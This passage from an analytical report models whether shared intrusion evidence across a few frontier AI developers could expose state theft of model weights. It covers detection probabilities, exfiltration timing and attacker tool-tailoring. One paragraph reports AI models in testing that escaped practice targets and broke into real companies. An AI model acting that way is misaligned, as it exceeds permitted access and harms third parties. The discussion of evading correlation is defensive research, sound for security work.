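# Whether attacks on a few frontier AI developers leave enough shared evidence to reveal stolen model weights

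## How one victim's discovery can expose a theft at another

In cross-victim correlation, investigators compare evidence from separate victims of computer intrusion to establish that one actor attacked several organisations, and to find victims who did not know they had been attacked. It works best when an attacker uses the same tools against many organisations. It is harder with frontier AI developers because there are only a handful of them, and a state that wants to copy their models can build a separate operation for each. One developer's discovery may then be of little use to the others.

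### What a thief would take

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored as a set of files. During training, software runs a huge body of data through the model and adjusts the numbers until the output improves. The US research organisation RAND (2024) reported that the files for the leading models of the time were terabytes in size. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

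A state that copies the files avoids that expense, along with the research and data collection behind it. RAND listed only two other things the thief would need. One is the computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which a thief might work out from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

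When someone steals a developer's model weights by copying them, the developer still has the originals, its service runs as before and its customers notice nothing. The only signs are traces of the copying, such as an entry in an access log or an unusual flow of data out of the network. Unless someone records and checks those traces, the developer has no reason to suspect a theft.

Very large files are harder to move unseen, which helps the defender somewhat. Sending two terabytes at a steady 10 megabits a second takes about eighteen and a half days, and sending them faster causes a larger increase in traffic. But the 38 routes to model weights that RAND catalogued include bribing staff and getting physical access to machines, and network monitoring can't detect weights carried out of the building on a disk.

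### Who holds frontier weights

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. As of December 2026, a strict list has only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Adding SpaceX, which owns xAI, makes four. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) named SpaceX and OpenAI among the companies chasing Anthropic. A broader list also includes Meta. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a building that other Meta staff cannot enter.

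The Chinese company Moonshot AI does not belong there, although Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, described it in July as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Fedasiuk (2026) noted in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Kimi K3 is an open-weight model. Moonshot publishes the weights, so nobody needs to steal them.

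That leaves between three and five companies with secrets of this kind. The weights may be stored in more places than that, and a thief needs a way into only one of them. RAND distinguished five settings that need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations that a separate organisation runs on its own premises.

### From one trace to a second victim

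In a hypothetical but typical case, security staff at a chip-design firm find an unfamiliar program on an engineer's laptop that contacts an outside machine every few hours. The machine is a command-and-control server, which an attacker uses to direct malware inside a victim's network. The staff now have several indicators of compromise, which are traces that others can search for: the server's domain name, its IP address, and the program's hash, a short string computed from the file and used to identify it.

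The firm passes the indicators to a security vendor, a government agency and some other companies. Each recipient searches its own records for a computer that held the file or contacted the address. A vendor can search many organisations at once because it holds telemetry, the security data it collects from its customers' systems. Each search is limited to the records that have been kept, so a company that deletes its connection logs after ninety days cannot find a contact from last year.

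Suppose an AI developer then finds a match, showing that one of its servers contacted the same address four months ago without anyone noticing. Investigators examine the server and compare the tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) in the two break-ins, meaning how the attacker works rather than the particular files and addresses used. In both cases, the intruder may have come in with a contractor's password, moved around with the administrators' own tools and packed up data in the same odd way before sending it out. If enough traits agree, analysts group the incidents into one activity cluster, which they can label and track before they can name the actor. The second victim's machines may yield new indicators, and the search begins again with those.

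Some matches are stronger evidence of a single attacker than others. A shared IP address may belong to a hosting company with thousands of customers, and unrelated groups buy the same hacking tools. A custom program found in two networks is much stronger evidence. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) stay useful for longer than IP addresses, because an attacker can rent a new server in minutes but changes habits slowly. However, TTPs are less specific, since many attackers use the same ones, such as logging in with stolen passwords.

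Something close to this chain happened in the summer of 2026, with AI models as the intruders. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack, according to *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review records of its own tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic found three occasions on which models that were supposed to attack practice software had gone onto the internet and broken into real companies, without Anthropic or the companies knowing.

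The case differs from espionage because no state was involved and Anthropic could search the attacker's records, since the attacker was its own model. News of a type of incident prompted that search. Even so, because Hugging Face had caught one break-in, other companies learned of different ones they had missed.

Telemetry can link attacks on different organisations sooner, since one observer may see many targets directly. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and traced it to what it judged with high confidence to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. Fortune (2025) reported that the group had tried to get into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic could connect those attempts without waiting for the targets to share evidence with each other.

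This works only if the attacker uses the same programs, servers or domains against more than one victim. States have good reason to do so, since RAND observed that they maintain reusable hacking capabilities, which make each additional attack cost far less than the first. But RAND also described the most highly resourced operations as rare, with dedicated teams that can tailor their work to each target. In a tailored operation the program, server and domain may all be new, in which case another company that searches for them will find nothing. Because there are only a few frontier developers, there are also few other companies that could make the first discovery.

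### Targeting, entry and theft

A match at an AI developer can support any of three conclusions, and they differ greatly in what they require.

| Conclusion | Evidence that would support it | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| An actor is targeting AI developers | Deceptive emails, false job applications or attacks on suppliers, with traits that link them | Developers, their staff and suppliers, email providers, security vendors |
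| The actor got into a given developer | The actor's program on an internal machine, or a login with stolen credentials | Mainly the developer; sometimes a vendor, or police who seize the actor's server |
| Weights left that developer | A record of access to the weight files together with a route out, or the copy itself | Mainly the developer; occasionally whoever finds the copy |

Evidence that a developer was targeted is the easiest kind to find. For example, Constantin reported that Anthropic, in the filing for its November 2026 stock-market listing, disclosed that people had applied for jobs there under false identities. That statement alone does not identify a state behind the applicants or establish that any of them were hired.

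An intruder who breaks into a developer's systems may still be far from the weights. In September 2026 CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. The break-in is evidence of weak defences, but it doesn't show that the researchers could have stolen a model. RAND made this distinction when it asked experts to score methods of attack. An attack counted as successful only if it brought the intruder nearer to the weights, so running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count.

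Investigators usually need the developer's own logs to tell whether weights were stolen. A vendor that watches traffic from outside may see a large encrypted transfer to a suspect server, but it generally cannot tell whether the transfer held weights, email or a backup. The developer can compare the time of the transfer with its record of who opened the weight files. A theft could also be revealed without those logs if police seized a server with the files on it, a defector talked, or the stolen model appeared in public, but an outside investigator cannot count on any of these.

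An intruder with enough control over a network can also delete or alter its logs. If a developer reports that it found no evidence of theft, the reliability of that finding depends heavily on how complete its logs were and whether the intruder could have had access to them. Comparing evidence across victims can still help, because it gives the developer a reason to investigate and a date to start from.

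### How well defended the developers are

The quality of those records depends on the developer's security, which is usually measured on RAND's five-level scale. Each level protects against a more capable class of attacker, and Level 5 should withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions. The lower levels differ in the attackers they stop and the evidence they would leave for an investigator.

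| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Monitoring it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | An access log or audit trail |
| 2 | Professionals who make moderate or untargeted efforts | Logs of all sensitive interactions; monitoring of weight copies |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Automated detection of anomalies; frequent checks for compromise |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware protection for the logs; a comprehensive alert system over them |

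RAND built the scale from written sources and interviews with 32 experts. It presented the measures as guidance, not as a complete standard. The experts agreed less about the most capable attackers than about weaker ones. A rating on the scale is therefore a judgement, and is most open to dispute at the levels that deal with state attackers.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3. It also reports that Anthropic disputed the newspaper's characterisation of the assessments and objected that RAND had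 made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

Anthropic's objection has some force, because outside assessors can miss internal controls such as logging. But according to Faisal, Anthropic had already conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. The company put sophisticated insiders "out of scope" for its current safeguards, along with states that chain zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor does not yet know about. It added that no frontier developer meets that bar. The dispute over level 3 therefore does little to settle the question of state theft, since protection against states begins at level 4.

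Level 3 introduces automated anomaly detection and frequent checks for compromise, and a developer that lacks some of these is less likely to notice by itself that its weights have been copied. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes Rosen's remedies, which include cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can reach. Such steps could also slow the companies' research. Rosen also argued that the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments. Those could directly help connect attacks on different companies, since an intelligence agency may know of a server or a method that no company has yet found.

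### The public record of stolen weights

In 2024 RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be taken back. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and neither leak was a theft by a state. Faisal's account of the December 2026 assessments describes state theft as a danger but includes no example of it.

Headlines about "model theft" can mislead because the term also covers incidents that don't involve stolen weights. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) described an accusation that Chinese companies had used networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities, which they could do through the public service without access to the weights. The same entry recorded that Anthropic had accidentally released 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code, a loss of secrets but not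 of weights.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no state has succeeded, and its strength depends on the chance, *d*, that a theft would have come to light by now. Let *p* be the probability one gave to a theft before considering the public silence. If there are no false confirmations, the probability after considering it is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). For example, if *p* is 30 percent and *d* is 80 percent, the probability falls to about 8 percent. If *d* is only 10 percent, it falls to about 28 percent.

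The second assumption seems closer to the truth for a capable state. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also noted that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, longer than some frontier models have existed.

However, a security official at one AI lab was reportedly unworried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. The story is third-hand. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that studied the security of AI developers, heard it from an insider and told The Washington Times (2024). The reasoning is also poor, because it assumes that a thief would release the stolen model. A state that wanted the model for its own intelligence work or weapons research would have good reason to keep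 it secret.

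## Theory: what the number of victims does to the chance of discovery

The chance that a theft is discovered depends partly on how many organisations the same actor has broken into, and on whether one victim's discovery helps another. A simple probability model can roughly estimate both effects, though its inputs are assumed rather than measured.

### A model of exposure

Suppose that one actor breaks into *n* organisations in a single campaign, meaning a set of intrusions or attempts with a common purpose. Let *p* now stand for the chance that a given victim notices the intruder within a year without outside help, and assume that each victim's chance is independent of the others'. All *n* victims miss the intruder with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one notices is

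1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A victim that has noticed nothing gains from this only if the finding reaches it. Let *r* be the chance that one victim's finding exposes a given other victim. For that to happen, the actor must have reused some trait, such as a program or a server, the first victim must share it, and the other must search records that still contain it. Each of the other *n* − 1 organisations then has a yearly chance of *pr* of exposing the silent victim, and the chance that at least one of them does is

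1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ⁻¹

With *p* at 5 percent, the formulas give these yearly chances:

| Victims | Anyone notices | Others expose a silent victim, reused tools (*r* = 0.5) | Others expose a silent victim, tailored tools (*r* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 38% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% | 22% |

If the actor reuses its tools, a silent victim will probably hear from another victim within the year when there are a hundred victims, but probably not when there are five. Tailoring the tools to each victim sharply reduces the chance in both cases, but a silent victim is still more likely to be exposed among a hundred victims of tailored tools (22 percent) than among five victims of reused tools (10 percent). The model leaves out chains, in which new indicators from a second victim's machines expose a third. This omission matters more in large campaigns,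 because five victims leave little room for chains.

The value of *r* also limits what cooperation can achieve. If reuse, sharing and a successful search each have an 80 percent chance, *r* is about 0.5. If the actor reuses a trait only 8 percent of the time and the other two chances stay the same, *r* is about 0.05. If the five companies shared everything and searched perfectly, the yearly chance of exposing a silent victim would rise from 10 to 15 percent with reused tools, but only from 1 percent to less than 2 percent with tailored tools, because there would be almost nothing to share.

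### Whether 5 percent is too low

Figures from real investigations suggest a higher *p*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median time before discovery was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, a median of 122 days means that 87 percent of intrusions are discovered within a year. The report also gives times of nearly 400 days for intruders using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives them lasting access to network equipment. If we treat that figure as a median, 47 percent are discovered within a year.

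These numbers cover only the intrusions that somebody found, so they overstate the chance of finding one. They also include intrusions that victims did not discover themselves. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims noticed the intrusion first 52 percent of the time and outsiders 34 percent. In the remaining 14 percent, the attackers announced themselves, which a spy has no reason to do. If victims also made about half of the discoveries in espionage cases, counting only those would lower the BRICKSTORM figure from 47 percent to roughly 25 percent.

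A *p* of 5 percent is therefore pessimistic for ordinary espionage, and more plausible for an operation that a state's best teams have prepared against one company. Raising *p* to 25 percent increases the chance that four other victims expose a silent one from 10 to 41 percent with reused tools, and from 1 to 5 percent with tailored tools. At this higher *p*, a silent company attacked with tailored tools is five times as likely to notice the intruder by itself as to learn of it from the others.

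### Discovery and the time a copy takes

The yearly chance of discovery implies a median wait, the time by which discovery is as likely as not. If *p* is 5 percent and the attacker reuses tools, the median wait for the other victims to expose a silent victim's intrusion is about seven years when there are five victims in total and a little over three months when there are a hundred. With tailored tools, the median wait is nearly seventy years for five victims and just under three years for a hundred.

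Copying two terabytes of weights at a modest speed takes less than three weeks, far less than most of these waits. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression could cut a slow covert transfer from months to days. They modelled detection as a fixed daily chance, here called *q*, so a copy lasting *T* days finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *q*)ᵀ. If *q* is 1 percent, a copy has a 37 percent chance of finishing unnoticed if it takes a hundred days and a 94 percent chance if it takes six.

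An intruder also has to find the weights and gain access to them, which gives the other victims more time to notice something. Suppose the whole operation takes 122 days, the median time that espionage went unnoticed in Mandiant's cases. If the intruder reuses tools, the chance that the other victims will expose the operation before it ends is 57 percent in a campaign with a hundred victims and 3 percent in a campaign with five. Comparing evidence among a few developers would therefore mostly reveal thefts that had already happened. This wouldn't recover the weights, but it would still help the affected developer close the way in before training its next model.

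### Adding the people and suppliers around the developers

The chance of discovery also depends on how many shared targets a state approaches. These may include people, suppliers or services connected to several AI developers. Suppose a state approaches 60 shared targets, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of providing a usable link, such as a fake recruiter's account that had also contacted someone at another company. The chance of at least one link in a year is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45 percent, and the median wait is about fourteen months.

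So 60 poor sources of evidence are more likely to lead to discovery than four fairly good ones. They also tend to provide evidence earlier, because an approach to a contractor or job seeker usually comes before the break-in it is meant to enable. A warning at that stage could prevent a theft.

However, the link may be evidence only of targeting, not of entry or theft. A researcher who receives a fake job offer may never open the attachment, and the sender may have wanted the researcher's cryptocurrency rather than model weights. Similarly, if a compromised supplier has thousands of customers, the attacker may have had no interest in the AI developers among them.

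If only one link in ten led a developer to an intruder, the yearly chance of finding an intruder this way would be about 6 percent, compared with 45 percent for finding a link. That is still higher than the 1 percent chance from comparing tailored intrusions at five developers. The advantage depends on the actor being less careful with its 60 approaches than with its few break-ins. An actor that made up a new identity for every approach would leave much less evidence to connect.

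### When every victim misses the same intruder

The model assumes that one victim's chance of noticing is independent of another's. This is its least realistic assumption, because the same actor is behind every intrusion. If that actor deletes its traces carefully at one company, it probably does so at all of them.

Suppose half of campaigns come from careless actors, with *p* at 9 percent and *r* at 0.95, and half from careful ones, with *p* at 1 percent and *r* at 0.05. The averages are still 5 percent and 0.5. In a campaign with a hundred victims, the other victims are almost certain to expose the attack on a given victim if the actor is careless, but have only a 5 percent chance if the actor is careful. The average is 52 percent, compared with 92 percent in the independent model. In a campaign with five victims, the chance is 30 percent for a careless actor and 0.2 percent for a careful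 one. The average of 15 percent is higher than the 10 percent in the table, but the whole increase comes from careless actors. The 0.2 percent figure is more relevant to a developer worried about a capable state.

A careful actor is also more likely to go unnoticed for a long time. If a campaign has hit five companies and none has noticed it after five years, the probability that the actor is careful rises from 50 to 89 percent on these assumptions.

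Victims can also share blind spots. Kutscher described espionage groups that settle in routers and in the devices that provide remote access to a company's network. These devices usually can't run the monitoring software found on laptops and servers. Short-lived logs are another common gap. If all five developers have the same gap, the theft is little more likely to be discovered than if there were only one victim. But common equipment also helps, because once anyone finds the flaw the intruder used, every company with that device knows what to check.

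### False links

Comparison can also wrongly link intrusions by different actors. Bayes' rule measures this risk. After investigators find a trait common to two intrusions, the odds that the same actor did both equal the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. The ratio is the probability of finding the trait in the second intrusion if the same actor did both, divided by the probability of finding it there if a different actor did the second.

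The assumed probability of a common author before the comparison is 2 percent, which may be too high. Berninger (2019) wrote in *Going ATOMIC* that the security company FireEye was tracking 50 named groups and thousands of unattributed clusters of activity.

Suppose that both intruders logged in with stolen passwords. If the same actor would do this again 90 percent of the time, and a different actor would do it 60 percent of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises from 2 to 3 percent. A program that investigators have never seen anywhere else is much stronger evidence. If the same actor would reuse it half the time, and a different actor would have it once in a thousand cases, the ratio is 500 and the probability rises from 2 to 91 percent.

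Many traits are closer to the stolen password. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) combines two public databases that together list 807 hacking groups. It links Mimikatz, a tool for extracting passwords, to 46 groups, the remote-control program PlugX to 25, and ShadowPad, which Chinese groups reportedly share privately, to seven. If two intrusions both involved ShadowPad and each of the seven groups was equally likely to be behind either one, the chance that the same group carried out both would be one in seven. For Mimikatz it would be one in 46. The true chances are probably lower, because public reports miss many users of a tool.

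Attackers' techniques are even less distinctive than their software. Only 34 percent of the groups in MITRE ATT&CK, the smaller of the two databases, had a technique that no other group was known to use. After Saha and colleagues added software, exploited flaws and techniques extracted from thousands of reports, 64 percent of all 807 groups still had nothing unique to them.

Investigators can combine weak traits. Ten independent traits, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the probability from 2 to 54 percent. But traits are rarely independent. Saha and colleagues found that groups known for sending malicious attachments were mostly the same groups known for getting people to open malicious files, so counting both traits as separate evidence overstates the match. However, two groups had few techniques in common on average, so an unusual combination might identify an actor when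 no single trait does. Saha and colleagues warned that gaps in the databases could also explain the small overlap.

More campaigns do not necessarily solve this problem. In *ARCANE*, Weinberg (2026) simulated 96 campaigns by eight state actors and tried to identify the actor behind each campaign from its accumulated record. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.85 between campaigns by the same actor and 0.80 between campaigns by different actors. The method identified the right actor 31 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. A simpler method that compared each campaign with an average profile of each actor scored 43 percent, although the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence about real attackers because Weinberg generated the data from published profiles, but it is plausible that real attackers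 are also hard to tell apart, since skilled groups from one country often use the same tools.

### What a small group makes easier

A small set of victims also has the advantage of producing fewer false links. Five companies form ten pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If one pair in a hundred shares a misleading trait, analysts comparing a hundred companies have about fifty false leads to rule out, while those comparing five usually have none. With so few false leads, analysts can follow up weak matches that they would have to ignore in a large investigation.

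Specialists can also search five companies much more thoroughly than a hundred. Suppose a yearly search by an outside team raised *p* from 5 to 40 percent. If the attacker used tailored tools, the other four companies would still have only an 8 percent chance of exposing a silent one. But the silent company would have a 40 percent chance of finding the intruder. Most of the benefit would come from searching each company well, and comparing them would add a little.

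Trust is also easier to establish among a few companies. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) quotes Chris Gibson, who heads an international association of incident-response teams, as saying that the teams best placed to handle the year's surge in software flaws have "trusted networks already in place". Gibson was speaking of organisations in general. Trust is harder for frontier developers in one respect, because they are commercial rivals and each may prefer not to tell the others about an intrusion. But five security chiefs can know each other personally and agree in advance who may see a finding and what they may do with it.

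### When a state would spend its best tool

So far *r* has been a fixed number. In practice the attacker chooses it by deciding whether to reuse a tool or keep it for one target. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) analysed the closely related choice of whether to use a secret means of attack now or save it for later. They called this means a resource, and it may combine several zero-days or include an insider.

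Their model has these quantities:

- Stealth, *S*, is the probability that the resource will still work next year if its owner uses it now.
- Persistence, *P*, is the probability that it will still work next year if its owner does not use it.
- The stakes, *s*, are what the owner would gain by using it today. The owner knows today's stakes, but only the likelihood of different stakes in the future.
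- The discount rate, *w*, is what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today. Axelrod and Iliev set it at 0.9.

The owner picks a threshold and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it. If *u* is the chance that they do in a given year, and *G* is the average gain when they do, the value of the resource is

*V* = *uG* / [(1 − *wP*) + *uw*(*P* − *S*)]

The rule for a single decision follows from the same model. Using the resource today brings *s* now and leaves a resource worth *wSV* on average. Holding it brings nothing now and leaves *wPV*. Use is therefore better when

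*s* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The right-hand side is the future value the owner expects to lose by using the resource. Low Stealth and high Persistence both raise it, which favours waiting. In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, a die roll sets each year's stakes, Persistence is 0.8 and Stealth is 0.4. The best policy is to act on a roll of 3 or more, which makes *V* 5.77 and the right-hand side about 2.1.

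A tool that works only once has a Stealth of zero. *CyGym* (2025), a simulation of attack and defence, treats zero-days this way, since its defender learns of the flaw as soon as the attacker exploits it. This assumption is harsh, because Axelrod and Iliev cited an average duration of 312 days for attacks that used zero-days. But it gives the strictest test of whether a target is worth using the tool on. With a Stealth of zero, the rule becomes *s* > *wPV*.

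A few international events matter far more than the rest, so Axelrod and Iliev also considered payoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of the even steps of a die. With a Persistence of 0.9 and a Stealth of zero, the owner should use the tool only for a payoff of 16 or 32. A state that followed this policy would not use its best tool on an ordinary technology company.

Frontier weights could easily be valuable enough to justify using a tool to steal them. If a state can build or buy another tool in time, the first is worth little more than the cost of replacing it. More than a decade ago, Axelrod and Iliev reported prices of over $100,000 for the most valuable zero-days. Suppose a complete set of tools and servers costs $10 million. At a Persistence of 0.9, using it once makes sense for any gain above about $8 million. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, but training cost is only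 a rough guide to what the weights are worth to a thief. A state can download open-weight models for free, so it gains only the value the stolen model adds over those.

The model's main weakness is its inputs. A University of Kent blog post objected that it requires users to guess probabilities and quantify things nobody can measure. Axelrod and Iliev applied it to four past cases, including Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, but they estimated the Stealth, Persistence and stakes after the events. The model is therefore more reliable for the direction of each effect than for any threshold.

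Persistence is the easiest input to check. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* summarised a RAND study of one group's collection of zero-days, which lasted 6.9 years on average. The chance that someone else would find a given flaw within a year was 5.7 percent. These figures suggest a yearly Persistence of roughly 0.87 to 0.94, though the collection was small and perhaps unusual. Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, cautioned that the rediscovery rate changes significantly with the interval chosen.

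AI may be lowering Persistence. In 2026 IT Brief New Zealand published an argument that AI makes independent discovery more likely and so shortens the useful life of a secret flaw. The evidence so far is mixed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) examined Project Glasswing, which gives software firms access to frontier AI for finding flaws. Attackers were not using the additional flaws it uncovered, and the number of zero-days at those firms had not changed. Six months was probably too short to see an effect, because the firms have only about four zero-days a month and attackers had developed most of them before the project began. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's ability to find flaws, found that three vendors were fixing their own code at many times the earlier rate, but that the time from an outside report to a fix had not noticeably shortened.

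If Persistence falls, the threshold for use also falls, and states will use their tools sooner. They would have more reason to use a good zero-day on a developer's current model instead of saving it for a future crisis.

The number of victims affects this decision through Stealth, a tool's chance of surviving a year of use. If discovery by any victim ruins the tool, Stealth is about *P*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *P* is the tool's Persistence, *p* is each victim's yearly chance of discovering it, and *n* is the number of victims. With *p* at 5 percent, Stealth is 5 percent below Persistence for one victim, 23 percent below for five, and close to zero for a hundred. A state that wants continued access to several developers, to copy each new model, therefore has a reason to use different tools against each one. In the table, this tailoring cuts the yearly chance that the others expose a silent developer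 from 10 to 1 percent. If access to a developer were worth $100 million, and exposure would end it, tailoring would save the state about $9 million a year per developer and be worth doing whenever the separate tools cost less than that.

In Axelrod and Iliev's account, the Chinese army carried out everyday espionage at moderate stakes, using methods that alert targets often caught, perhaps because the tools would soon have expired anyway and many targets were slow to notice. They also warned defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate. Routine attacks on AI developers may involve only tools that a state is willing to lose.

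## Measurement studies: how often separate observers see the same attacker

The theory section uses an assumed value for *r*, the chance that one victim's finding exposes another. The nearest real data come from studies comparing what different security companies have recorded about the same attackers. If two companies that each watch many networks rarely record the same indicators, a trace found in one network will often match nothing recorded elsewhere.

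### How little two vendors had in common

*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors of threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and how they work. Leading vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year and forbid customers to share the data. One researcher got access by working as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both. The material ran from 2013 to 2018 and contained 7,308 reports with 420,173 indicators.

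Vendors give the same actor different names, so the researchers matched the names using a list kept by security researcher Florian Roth. They found 22 actors that both vendors claimed to track. For each actor, they calculated the share of the two vendors' combined indicators that appeared in both collections. The average was 2.8 percent for IP addresses, 4.0 percent for domains and 2.5 percent for file hashes. The highest figure for any actor was 21 percent, and a handful of actors accounted for most of the overlap.

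If both vendors held the same number of indicators for an actor, these averages would mean that each had only 5 to 8 percent of the other's. An investigator needs just one match, though, so the chance of finding one depends heavily on how many indicators an intrusion leaves. Suppose a second observer has a 5 percent chance of already holding any given indicator. An intrusion that leaves a hundred indicators is then almost certain to produce a match. One that leaves ten has a 40 percent chance, and one that leaves three has a 14 percent chance. A campaign that used separate servers for each of a few target companies would leave few indicators to compare. The real chances are more uneven, because a vendor that has seen one of an actor's servers has often seen several, and for most of the 22 actors the two vendors shared almost nothing.

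The two vendors' full collections overlapped slightly more. Over five months of 2018, 13 percent of the smaller vendor's indicators also appeared in the larger vendor's collection, and 1.3 percent of the larger vendor's appeared in the smaller one's. If the vendors' sightings were independent, the larger vendor would have seen about 13 percent of all relevant activity and the smaller about 1.3 percent, for a combined share of about 14 percent. The true share is probably higher, because vendors with different customers see different attacks and so overlap less than independent observers would.

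When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second listed it an average of more than a month after the first, though this is based on only 44 indicators. A thief could finish copying the weights in less time.

These figures probably understate *r*. A feed contains only what a vendor noticed and chose to publish, whereas a company that receives an indicator from another victim can search its stored records for it, which would find matches that comparing two feeds does not. However, Bouwman and colleagues saw little sign that the vendors searched successfully for each other's indicators, since an indicator almost never passed from one feed to the other within a week. They contrasted their results with a claim by a senior director at the security company CrowdStrike that an attacker detected on one machine must scrap all its infrastructure. An attacker whose servers appear in only one vendor's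 feed may be able to keep some of its infrastructure.

The study used eight-year-old data from one customer's subscriptions to two vendors, and any mistakes in the list of names would have lowered the measured overlap. There is little newer evidence of this kind. Jin, Kim and colleagues noted in *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* that few empirical studies had examined how well shared threat data helps to counter attacks.

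### Attacks on many machines and attacks on few

Cheaper sources have similar gaps. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, covers 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of file hashes, collected from December 2017 to July 2018. For four of the six types of threat, including servers that distribute or control malware, more than 97 percent of the addresses appeared in only one feed. Almost none of the 944,257 entries in the largest feed of file hashes appeared in any of the other seven. Data from 2016 on most of the same address feeds gave a similar result.

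Li and colleagues also checked some of the feeds against an unusually complete record. The University of California, San Diego monitors a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Nobody has a normal reason to contact them, so a computer that tries many of them is probably scanning the internet for weaknesses. In three months, the university recorded 20.7 million addresses that were scanning. All the scanner feeds combined contained 1.7 percent of them. The feeds contained around 10 percent of the scanners that tried more than 10,000 of the monitored addresses in a day, and a higher share of larger scanners.

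Unlike a tailored operation, scanning reaches almost anyone, yet the feeds missed most of it. Attackers that contacted more machines were more likely to appear in the feeds. Both results fit the theory section's argument that small campaigns are harder to see, but they are only indirect evidence about espionage. Most of these feeds cover ordinary crime, and a provider has little reason to list every minor scanner.

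Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, studied attacks closer to those a state might use against an AI developer. They had telemetry from 11 million computers running software from the security company Symantec, including a record of about 300 million different downloaded program files. For flaws that were already public, they found the hashes of malicious files that exploited them, then searched the download records for each file's earliest appearance. If a computer had downloaded a file before the flaw it exploited was published, the flaw had been a zero-day.

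They found 18 zero-days this way, including 11 not previously known to be zero-days. These attacks lasted an average of 312 days before the flaw became public, which is the figure Axelrod and Iliev cited. The shortest lasted 19 days and the longest 30 months, and Dumitraș gave a median of eight months in *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks*. These durations are lower bounds, because the attacks may have begun before the first recorded download.

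Fifteen of the 18 zero-days reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. The median was 14 computers, and four of the zero-days turned up on only one. This is encouraging for defenders, since a search of old records picked out a single computer among millions. An AI developer with equally good records could find an old intrusion the same way if someone gave it the right hash.

The search could find an attack only if somebody had discovered the flaw and the file on the victim's computer was identical to one that Symantec had already identified. A tailored operation might not meet these requirements. Bilge and Dumitras found only two a year of the zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had reported, and missed an average of eight. Some of the missed attacks used malware that changes its file with each copy, and others were highly targeted. Their records also covered only customers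 who had agreed to share data. The study dealt with flaws in Windows and Windows software, whereas AI developers generally train their models on Linux servers.

Attacks that reached many computers were not always discovered quickly. The attack that lasted 30 months reached about 1.5 million computers in the sample, while the four zero-days that were each seen on only one computer lasted 19, 56, 149 and 495 days. Part of the difference comes from the method, because an attack on many computers is more likely to leave an early download in the records and so appear to last longer. Even so, the 30-month attack shows that a million victims do not guarantee quick discovery. It went undiscovered for so long because defenders did not recognise the file as malicious.

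### What more sharing added

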